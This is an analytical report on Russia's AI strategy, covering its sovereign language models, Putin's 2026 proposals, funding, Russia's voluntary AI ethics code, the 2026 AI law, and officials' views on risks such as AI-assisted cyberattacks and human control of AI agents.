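Alexander Vedyakhin, Gref's first deputy at Sber, made the clearest case for building Russian models in an interview at the 2025 conference. "AI is like a nuclear project," he told Bryanski of Reuters (*New AI club will bestow nuclear-like power on the winners*). He argued that a country either has its own large language model or it doesn't, and that Russia is one of seven countries with home-grown AI technology. He said Russia needs at least two or three original models, not "retrained foreign models", for sensitive uses such as online public services, healthcare and education.

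The comparison with nuclear weapons is striking, but anyone with enough computers can download and run a capable language model, so the line between members and non-members is blurry. Even a crude bomb deters an enemy, whereas a mediocre model is of little use. Vedyakhin also has an obvious interest in the argument, since Sber would build one of the two or three models.

His distinction between original and retrained models does matter, though. A developer who trains a model from scratch starts with random weights and adjusts them over an enormous amount of text, which takes many chips and months of work. A developer who retrains a foreign model starts with published weights and continues the training, for example on Russian text. This is far cheaper because another company has already paid for the first stage.

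No one abroad can shut down a retrained model, but the Russian developer usually can't inspect the original training data and depends on foreign developers to publish a better model.

Russian companies both train models from scratch and build on foreign ones. Sber says that it trained its main GigaChat models from scratch. Yandex said in 2025 that it had trained the small YandexGPT 5 Lite from scratch but had started the larger YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family. T-Bank also built its T-Pro models on Qwen. These are the developers' own accounts of models from 2024 and 2025, and their newer models may differ. If the accounts are accurate, Sber is the clearest Russian member of the club that its own executive described.

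Putin has since asked for more than Vedyakhin did. According to www1.ru, he said at the April 2026 meeting that the full cycle of developing and training foundation models should proceed without regard to foreign algorithm libraries. Taken literally, this would rule out the free software tools that almost every AI developer uses. The 2019 strategy took the opposite and more sensible approach of encouraging Russian programmers to contribute to international open-source libraries and to write libraries that the whole world would use.

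### How far behind?

Vedyakhin conceded that Russia would struggle to match the leaders in computing power, especially under sanctions, and that the gap was likely to grow. His admission is more credible than most Russian statements about AI because he had strong reasons to say the opposite.

The economy ministry is nearly as frank in its slides, where it sorts countries into leaders, countries with AI of their own, and consumers. It lists the United States and China as leaders and puts Russia in the middle group with India, South Korea, Japan and EU countries. It describes this group as trying to catch up. The ministry also says that world AI rankings aren't objective and that Russia should develop its own. The criticism may be partly right, because many tests favour English, but a country that designs its own ranking will have trouble persuading others to accept the result.

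In March 2026 Mishustin claimed that the generative technology in Yandex's assistant Alice had already surpassed the foreign services available, according to Business Magazine. If he meant services available in Russia, that could be a much weaker claim, because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there. The claim is hard to reconcile with the views of his economy ministry, and Bryanski also described Russia as lagging the United States and China when reporting on the 2025 conference.

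In 2023 Putin promised to expand Russia's supercomputers for generative AI and train a new generation of developers, according to www1.ru's *Supercomputers, access to technology from the school bench* (2023). The following September, bne IntelliNews' *Russia's AI ambitions may hit the wall* (2024) warned of shortages of investment, equipment and staff. Two years on, the ministry's slides still list computing power and scientists among the main problems. In January 2026 Mishustin gave ministries new orders to expand the production of Russian computing equipment, according to AK&M's *Mikhail Mishustin instructed to update the communications industry development strategy* (2026). However, factories for advanced chips take years to build even without sanctions.

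Progress on the research workforce is more mixed. The war drove many scientists abroad, yet the ministry says the number of people working in AI research has more than doubled. It still describes them as "extremely few" compared with those in the ten main competing countries, and adds that most top conferences restrict Russian participants.

The state has caused some of the damage itself. The 2019 strategy aimed to end the shortage of specialists by 2030, partly by attracting foreigners. The ministry now complains of initiatives that would require certification of every AI model and 70 days of approvals before a foreigner could join Russian AI research. Such a delay seems at odds with Putin's 2023 promise of "one of the most comfortable jurisdictions in the world" for developing AI.

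### What Putin proposed in 2026

At the 2026 conference Putin proposed a new round of policy. RT en Español's *Putin plantea renovar la estrategia nacional rusa sobre la IA* (2026) reports that he recalled once saying the leader in AI would be master of the world, and said the situation had changed drastically. He said owning the latest AI was no longer enough, so he wanted to reorganise management, production and social services so that people and autonomous systems could work together.

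For this, Putin proposed updating the national strategy "to 2036" and approving the action plan. *Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года* (Балакирев, 2026) gives his wording, which can be read to mean that the current strategy already runs to 2036. It runs to 2030, so he most likely meant that the new version would run six years longer.

The most consequential proposal concerned funding for Russian models. Putin said Russia should create "an economic basis for investment" in sovereign AI by speeding up its adoption everywhere, and asked the government for further measures, including laws, according to RIA Novosti's *Путин поручил бизнесу предложить возможности для развития суверенного ИИ* (2026). If enough hospitals, factories and ministries buy Russian AI, the developers will have money to train the next model. His suggestion that smartphones should offer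 a choice of AI apps would also help by exposing more potential customers to GigaChat and Alice.

The plan is reasonable, but judging by the government's own figures, developers may see only a small share of the benefit even if adoption succeeds, and they are the ones who must buy the chips. The strategy aims for at least 60 billion roubles a year in sales of AI services by 2030 (around $656 million, according to TASS), while the 11 trillion roubles of extra GDP would go mostly to the companies that use AI. Балакирев reports that the economy minister, Maxim Reshetnikov, had made a similar point, saying that AI already earns profits for businesses but that developers still have to work out how to make money from it.

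The federal AI project, approved in 2021, had 24.1 billion roubles from the state budget and 5.1 billion from other sources, according to *National strategy* on the National portal in the field of AI. The budget share is worth roughly $260 million at the exchange rate TASS used. That can support research centres and grants, but it's a small sum for a country that wants several foundation models of its own.

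### Power stations and loans

Putin also proposed public-private partnerships to build data centres quickly and connect them directly to existing power stations, according to Kommersant's *Путин предложил строить дата-центры по схеме ГЧП* (2026). He assigned the new presidential commission to work out the details, CNews reported.

He also called for large and small nuclear plants to power AI. He had made the same case in 2025, when he described plans for 38 nuclear units in less than two decades, mostly in the Urals, Siberia and the Far East, with almost as much capacity as all of Russia's working reactors. He also promised mass production of small floating and land-based plants, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Russia has strengths here, including a small floating plant already operating in the Arctic. But most of the new reactors will come too late for the 2030 targets, so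 connecting data centres to existing stations is more practical. Extra electricity also won't do much for data centres that can't get chips, which are scarcer in Russia than power.

In the same 2026 speech, Putin doubted whether the largest models were worth the money. He said their cost keeps rising, they require "huge new investments", and their long-term commercial success is "most likely not guaranteed". He warned that this creates risks for the banks that lend to such projects, at an event hosted by a bank that is also building such models. Sputnik carried the remarks in English.

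Sber's leaders have been calmer about Russia's exposure to an AI bubble. On the day of the speech, Gref said the bubble was deflating smoothly and posed no risk of a financial crisis, Vedomosti reported. A year earlier, Vedyakhin had told Bryanski that returns on AI investment were "either very distant or not visible at all", but that Russia was immune to a bubble because it hadn't invested too much. He's probably right, but the low spending is also one reason to expect Russia to stay behind.

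At an investment forum run by the state bank VTB on 1 December, Putin warned of serious risks in AI investment, including from loans for infrastructure not yet built, according to Savkina (2026), in *Путин: инвестиции в ИИ создают риски из-за кредитов под еще не построенную инфраструктуру*. He may have been thinking mainly of the American building boom. But five days earlier he had asked for a system to build Russian data centres quickly with private money, and investors would probably need to borrow some of it before the centres exist.

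## What have speakers said about AI risk, and what does Russia's AI ethics code require?

Putin and Gref both accept that AI is risky, but they would rather manage the risks through voluntary ethical standards, better cybersecurity and human supervision than through bans. The oldest part of this approach is the voluntary AI ethics code, which Russian companies and institutions began signing in 2021. In July 2026 the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed a law on AI, but it is mostly about supporting Russian models.

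### A code signed two weeks before the conference

Putin called for a moral and ethical code for AI in December 2020, the same month as that year's AI Journey, according to TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia*. The AI Alliance wrote the code with the government's Analytical Centre and the economy ministry. Sber, Yandex, VK, MTS and the state nuclear company Rosatom were among the first organisations to sign it, on 26 October 2021 at a Moscow forum called "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence: The Beginning of Trust", 15 days before that year's AI Journey opened.

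In the AI Alliance's announcement of the signing, Sber's Alexander Vedyakhin gave a good reason to worry about AI. He said it has "a certain level of independence in decision-making" and that people can't always tell how it reaches its decisions. He proposed building trust, which he also expected to expand the Russian AI industry. Rules can do both, but a company that mainly wants people to trust its product has less reason to publicise what goes wrong.

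Eight more organisations joined the code at AI Journey that November, bringing the total to about 30, according to its official website, the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code*. TASS's *Over 100 organizations will sign Code on AI ethics* (2021) reported that Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko had forecast more than 100 by the end of the year. Putin told the conference that AI breakthroughs should help people, not harm them, but CNA's summary of his speech contains nothing about the code.

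Later conferences served mainly as signing ceremonies, with 12 new signatories at one, 11 in 2023 and 17 at another. At one session, Anna Abramova, who directs the AI centre at the diplomatic university MGIMO, called AI ethics "a foundational value" for the industry's future development, according to MGIMO's *Anna Abramova took part in the AI Journey conference*.

### What signatories agree to

The code, *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта*, covers AI for civil purposes in areas where Russian law has no rules yet. Its strongest provision is that a person or company must always answer for what an AI system does, so a company that follows it can't blame the algorithm when a customer is injured. Signatories also must not hand moral choices over to AI.

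The provision on oversight is softer. Signatories should supervise every AI system, to a degree that depends on its purpose. They can do this by recording how it runs, and they should allow a person to cancel or prevent its socially and legally significant decisions. But this applies only "where reasonably applicable", and in practice the signatory decides what is reasonable.

Signatories to the code must not let anyone use AI to harm people, property or the environment, and must protect their systems from outside interference. The code also recommends that they assess risks and warn other developers about critical vulnerabilities. Neutral third-party assessments of critical systems are welcome in special cases, provided they don't endanger the developer's trade secrets.

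The code's recommendation to tell users that they are dealing with AI applies only when their rights or critical areas of their lives are at stake. In those cases, it also recommends letting them end the interaction. The commission that runs the code defends this limit on its website, arguing that disclosure may be unjustified or the use of AI already obvious. The second reason is sensible, but the first could excuse almost any failure to disclose.

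The code has a similar gap on discrimination. Signatories must take steps to ensure that their algorithms and data don't lead to *intentional* discrimination, but the code only recommends that they look for other kinds. Most unfairness in AI is probably unintentional. For example, a bank's model might learn from old lending decisions to reject applicants from a particular region, without anyone at the bank wanting that.

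One forward-looking provision of Russia's AI ethics code refers in its heading to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly makes itself more capable. Signatories are supposed to cooperate in finding out how developers might create "strong" AI, meaning general systems rather than tools for one task, and in preventing the threats it poses. The state is supposed to control the use of strong AI. The provision is a single short paragraph and contains no tests, thresholds or explanation of what the state would do.

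Russia's AI ethics code excludes all military AI, so it doesn't cover autonomous weapons. The European Union's AI Act also has a military exemption, so the exclusion isn't unusual. It still matters because Russia is at war and its president asked in April 2026 for closer links between AI and defence.

### Who checks?

Each signatory appoints an ethics officer, if possible within two months of joining. A commission considers applications and keeps a public register, and the AI Alliance provides its secretariat. A working group sets criteria for compliance and assesses whether signatories meet them. Anyone can report unethical use of AI through the code's website.

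The commission's chairman is Andrey Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank, who also sits on the working group that assesses compliance. The code contains no penalties and no procedure for expelling members. Its one incentive is that officials may take membership into account when they give out support, which encourages organizations to sign the code much more than to obey it.

The code has 1,294 signatories, according to the AI Alliance. In 2024, soon after the total passed 400, another 423 organisations signed on the sidelines of a single technology congress. It seems unlikely that anyone looked closely at how all of them used AI. That December, Gref said the Alliance had over 800 member companies, all of them signatories. He may have been counting the code's signatories rather than the Alliance's members, since the 423 new signatories and the earlier 400 or so add up to about 820.

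The website lists dozens of past events. Most are signings, forums and meetings, and none is a ruling against a signatory.

The commission has done some useful work, though. Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* (2025), a promotional piece for an event where organisations sign the code, lists guidance on recommender systems, digital replicas of people and autonomous transport. It also mentions a separate code for healthcare and a white paper on 42 ethical issues, written by more than 90 experts. Developers who want to behave well can learn something from these documents, but the code does little to make other developers follow them.

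### The 2026 law

Russia has had a binding federal law on AI since April 2020, but it only set up a special legal regime for AI in Moscow. The Duma passed a broader law, "On Support for the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies", in July 2026, CNews reported. According to Izvestia's *Госдума приняла закон о регулировании ИИ-технологий* (2026), the law still needed approval from the upper house and Putin, and was then to take effect in September, with some parts delayed until 1 March 2027. By late November the digital ministry was drafting the by-laws, which suggests that both had approved it.

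The version of the bill that passed its first reading applied to foundation models with at least 1 billion parameters, including models that companies offer to users in Russia. This is a low threshold, since Yandex's small YandexGPT 5 Lite has 8 billion. Under the bill, the state would support "sovereign" and "national" models for the sake of technological independence and traditional Russian spiritual and moral values, according to the Moskva news agency's *Госдума одобрила законопроект о поддержке развития ИИ*.

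The same version of the bill allowed other laws and presidential acts to set special rules for defence, state security, policing, public administration and other fields. These could be stricter than the general rules, but they let the state set its own rules in the fields where a mistake or an abuse could do the most damage.

On 27 November, the day after Putin's conference speech, the digital ministry announced a package of documents it had written with the industry on regulating and developing large foundation models (CNews; Vedomosti). The draft by-laws were already open for public discussion, according to *Минцифры определило требования к ИИ-моделям* (2026) on Life.ru, a news site that the ministry helps to fund.

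An expert interviewed by the radio station Business FM thought the rules could slow the development of Russian models by creating bureaucratic obstacles for companies (*Эксперт о новых правилах развития ИИ в РФ*, 2026). This is awkward for Putin, who had warned against excessive prohibitions in a speech a day earlier. But he had also asked in that speech for Russia to set its own requirements for its models, so the ministry can fairly say it is doing what he wanted.

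### Which risks get attention?

Speakers at AI Journey have talked by far the most about dependence on foreign technology, including Putin's fear that foreign models carry foreign values. The second most discussed risk is misuse by criminals and hostile states, which was one of the main themes of Putin's 2026 speech. Speakers have worried more about AI's effect on education than on jobs. They have mentioned loss of control over AI since at least 2020, but usually briefly.

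### Could a machine be president?

At the 2020 conference, a virtual assistant called Afina asked Putin whether AI could become president. "I hope not. At any rate, not yet," he replied, according to Interfax's *Putin explains why AI cannot yet run country* (2020). He said AI has no heart, soul, compassion or conscience, and that presidents sometimes have to make decisions that look irrational, for instance on pensions or healthcare, because they are deciding for living people.

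A Swiss scientist compared AI systems to young children who gradually learn new skills. Putin answered that young children can't be elected president. He seemed to accept that this could change, because he said only that the question was irrelevant for now and "we shall see".

Putin was more serious elsewhere in the same discussion. A Russian trade magazine printed excerpts from the transcript as *Человек должен контролировать машины* (2022). He said AI, like nuclear energy, is safe or dangerous depending on how carefully people handle it, and that people should think about the risks in advance. He expected machines to control people "to a significant degree", but said people must ultimately control the machines.

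By 2024 Putin was taking the prospect of more capable systems seriously. According to the President of Russia's transcript, he told the conference that a growing number of experts expected better reasoning to lead to strong AI, which would surpass humans in key activities. He proposed an international session on the future of AI, partly to respond to new risks. But he also said Russia had a duty to be an equal participant in the "global race" to create strong AI. The ethics code relies on state control as a safeguard, which is less reassuring when the head of state is urging developers to race.

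None of the five experts who spoke after the president that day raised loss of control, judging by the Kremlin's summaries of their remarks. This isn't surprising, because they had come to describe useful applications, but it means he heard no scientist on that stage explain why people might fail to control a system more capable than themselves.

### Human control of AI agents

In 2026 Putin raised a more immediate concern, saying that AI had reached a "qualitatively different level of autonomy" because models that only answered questions a couple of years earlier were becoming the brains of AI agents. According to RIA Novosti, he said these agents plan their work, connect to other devices, analyse the information stored on them, and check and correct their own mistakes. He called for human control over what the agents do, according to RBC's *Путин напомнил о «черном октябре», говоря о регулировании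 ИИ* (2026).

Almost everyone agrees with that, but "human control" can mean very different things. If a person has to approve every step, the agent is fairly safe but saves little time. If a person approves only the important steps, someone must decide beforehand which those are. If a person only reads the records afterwards, harm may already have happened.

Sber's demonstration, in which one agent bought reagent from another, is an easy case because it involved a single large purchase that a manager could review. No one could review thousands of small purchases a day. Putin also wants Russia to adopt AI quickly and everywhere, which will push companies towards the lightest kind of control.

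### "Black October"

In 2026, Putin warned mainly about misuse. He said AI can multiply people's abilities but also their mistakes and "malicious intent", and that incidents involving AI had already increased several times over worldwide, RIA Novosti reported. He also said that giving AI access to data, systems and resources could create further threats. According to Vesti, he said specialists were calling October 2026 "black October" because of a sharp increase in AI-assisted cyberattacks.

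AI-assisted attacks did increase. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in them since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of these breaches, though not necessarily all, are thought to involve AI.

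The British agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. These findings don't support the suggestion in "Black October" that attackers had a new weapon. They are encouraging for Putin's preferred approach. Vesti reported that he asked for effective protection of the state, critical infrastructure, citizens and businesses, without "excessive prohibitions" or attempts to block technology. Installing updates and limiting what each account can do would be a good start and wouldn't require any bans.

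At the 2024 conference, Gref spoke about ordinary crime, including fake content and criminals who use AI to steal people's money through messaging apps. He said developers had a duty to build systems that make this impossible. That is too much to ask, but he was right that the largest developers have a special responsibility to prevent misuse.

Speakers paid much less attention to misuse by the state. In 2024 Putin said that robberies in Moscow had fallen by a factor of 10.5 and burglaries by a factor of almost 35, "precisely because of" AI. He gave no evidence that AI alone was responsible, and he didn't mention that the cameras and software used to catch burglars can also be used to track down protesters.

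Putin came closer to the subject in October 2026 at the Valdai Discussion Club, an annual foreign policy meeting in Russia. He warned that "digital totalitarianism" would be as grim and inhumane as past totalitarian societies, according to Zamakhina's report for the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Путин предупредил об опасности цифрового тоталитаризма* (2026). But he was describing a fear that unnamed people would use algorithms to make everyone the same. The warning applies at least as well to a government that supervises the values of its country's AI models.

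### Schools and jobs

Aakash Guglani, an Indian technology policy specialist, argued at the 2024 conference that a narrow group of technology companies shouldn't decide children's future, and that AI should strengthen teachers without replacing them. Putin interrupted to say he completely agreed that large corporations shouldn't be in charge of bringing AI into schools. A few minutes later he praised Sberbank's AI for saving teachers time. Sberbank is the kind of large corporation Guglani was worried about, though Putin's two remarks are compatible if schools and the state keep control.

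By 2026 Putin was also worried about AI's effect on people's minds. Vesti reported him as saying that working with AI must not cause human intelligence to fade, and RuNews24's *Путин предупредил об угрозе «кнопки»* (2026) reported his warning that thoughtless use could damage education. Under a related 2021 rule in the ethics code, developers should predict harm to people's cognitive abilities and not build systems intended to cause it. The rule would allow a homework assistant that made pupils lazy if its developers did not intend that effect.

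Speakers have mostly been optimistic about AI's effect on jobs. In 2021 Maxim Oreshkin said AI and digitalisation could create more than 3 million jobs in Russia by 2025 (CNA). In 2023 Putin said that AI can't replace doctors or teachers but may be able to replace their assistants (Meduza), which could affect many workers.

### Gref and the "monster"

Gref told the 2024 conference that AI has immense potential "alongside risks", and that the new international alliance would bring researchers together to address them. Outside AI Journey, he has mostly tried to reassure people. In June 2026 he described AI as aimed at "hacking" the brain, but warned against exaggerating its risks. In September he said AI wouldn't be a "monster" that replaces human reason, though in October he called the pace of its development a major challenge. At the time of the November conference, he reassured people about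 the investment bubble.

Gref sells AI, so his reassurance about it is weaker evidence than his admission that its pace is hard to deal with. Still, he knows the technology far better than most bankers, and some fears about it are surely exaggerated. Not everyone in the Russian establishment shares his calm. On the day of Putin's 2026 speech, RBC reported that Patriarch Kirill, head of the Russian Orthodox Church, saw the development of AI as a sign that the apocalypse was approaching.

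### Is restriction impossible?

Putin has repeatedly argued against banning AI. According to Meduza, he said in 2023 that if Russia banned a technology, the technology would develop elsewhere and Russia would fall behind. At Valdai in 2026, he said that nobody can stop technical progress, but that people must understand its consequences.

The case for his view is strong. AI models are software, which people can copy cheaply, and no government can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Companies and armies in many countries want the technology badly. An agreement to limit it would also be hard to verify, because a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one doing something harmless.

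The best argument that AI can be restricted starts with Putin's 2020 comparison of it to nuclear technology. Governments kept nuclear technology but restricted access to the materials and sent inspectors to check, and far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than could have built them. Governments could restrict advanced chips in a similar way, because only a few companies can make them and the largest AI models need huge numbers of them. Western chip sanctions have held back Russia's computing capacity, which is some evidence that this can work. Russians still use AI and build on Chinese models, however, so the controls seem to slow the training of new models much more than the use of existing ones.

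Putin is probably right that a ban in Russia alone would achieve little, but few people who want to restrict AI are asking for that. A more serious proposal is an agreement among the leading countries to limit the most powerful models. His argument that the technology would develop elsewhere is much weaker if the other countries able to develop it have also signed. Russia might gain from such an agreement, because a country that is behind in AI has more reason than the leaders to want development slowed.
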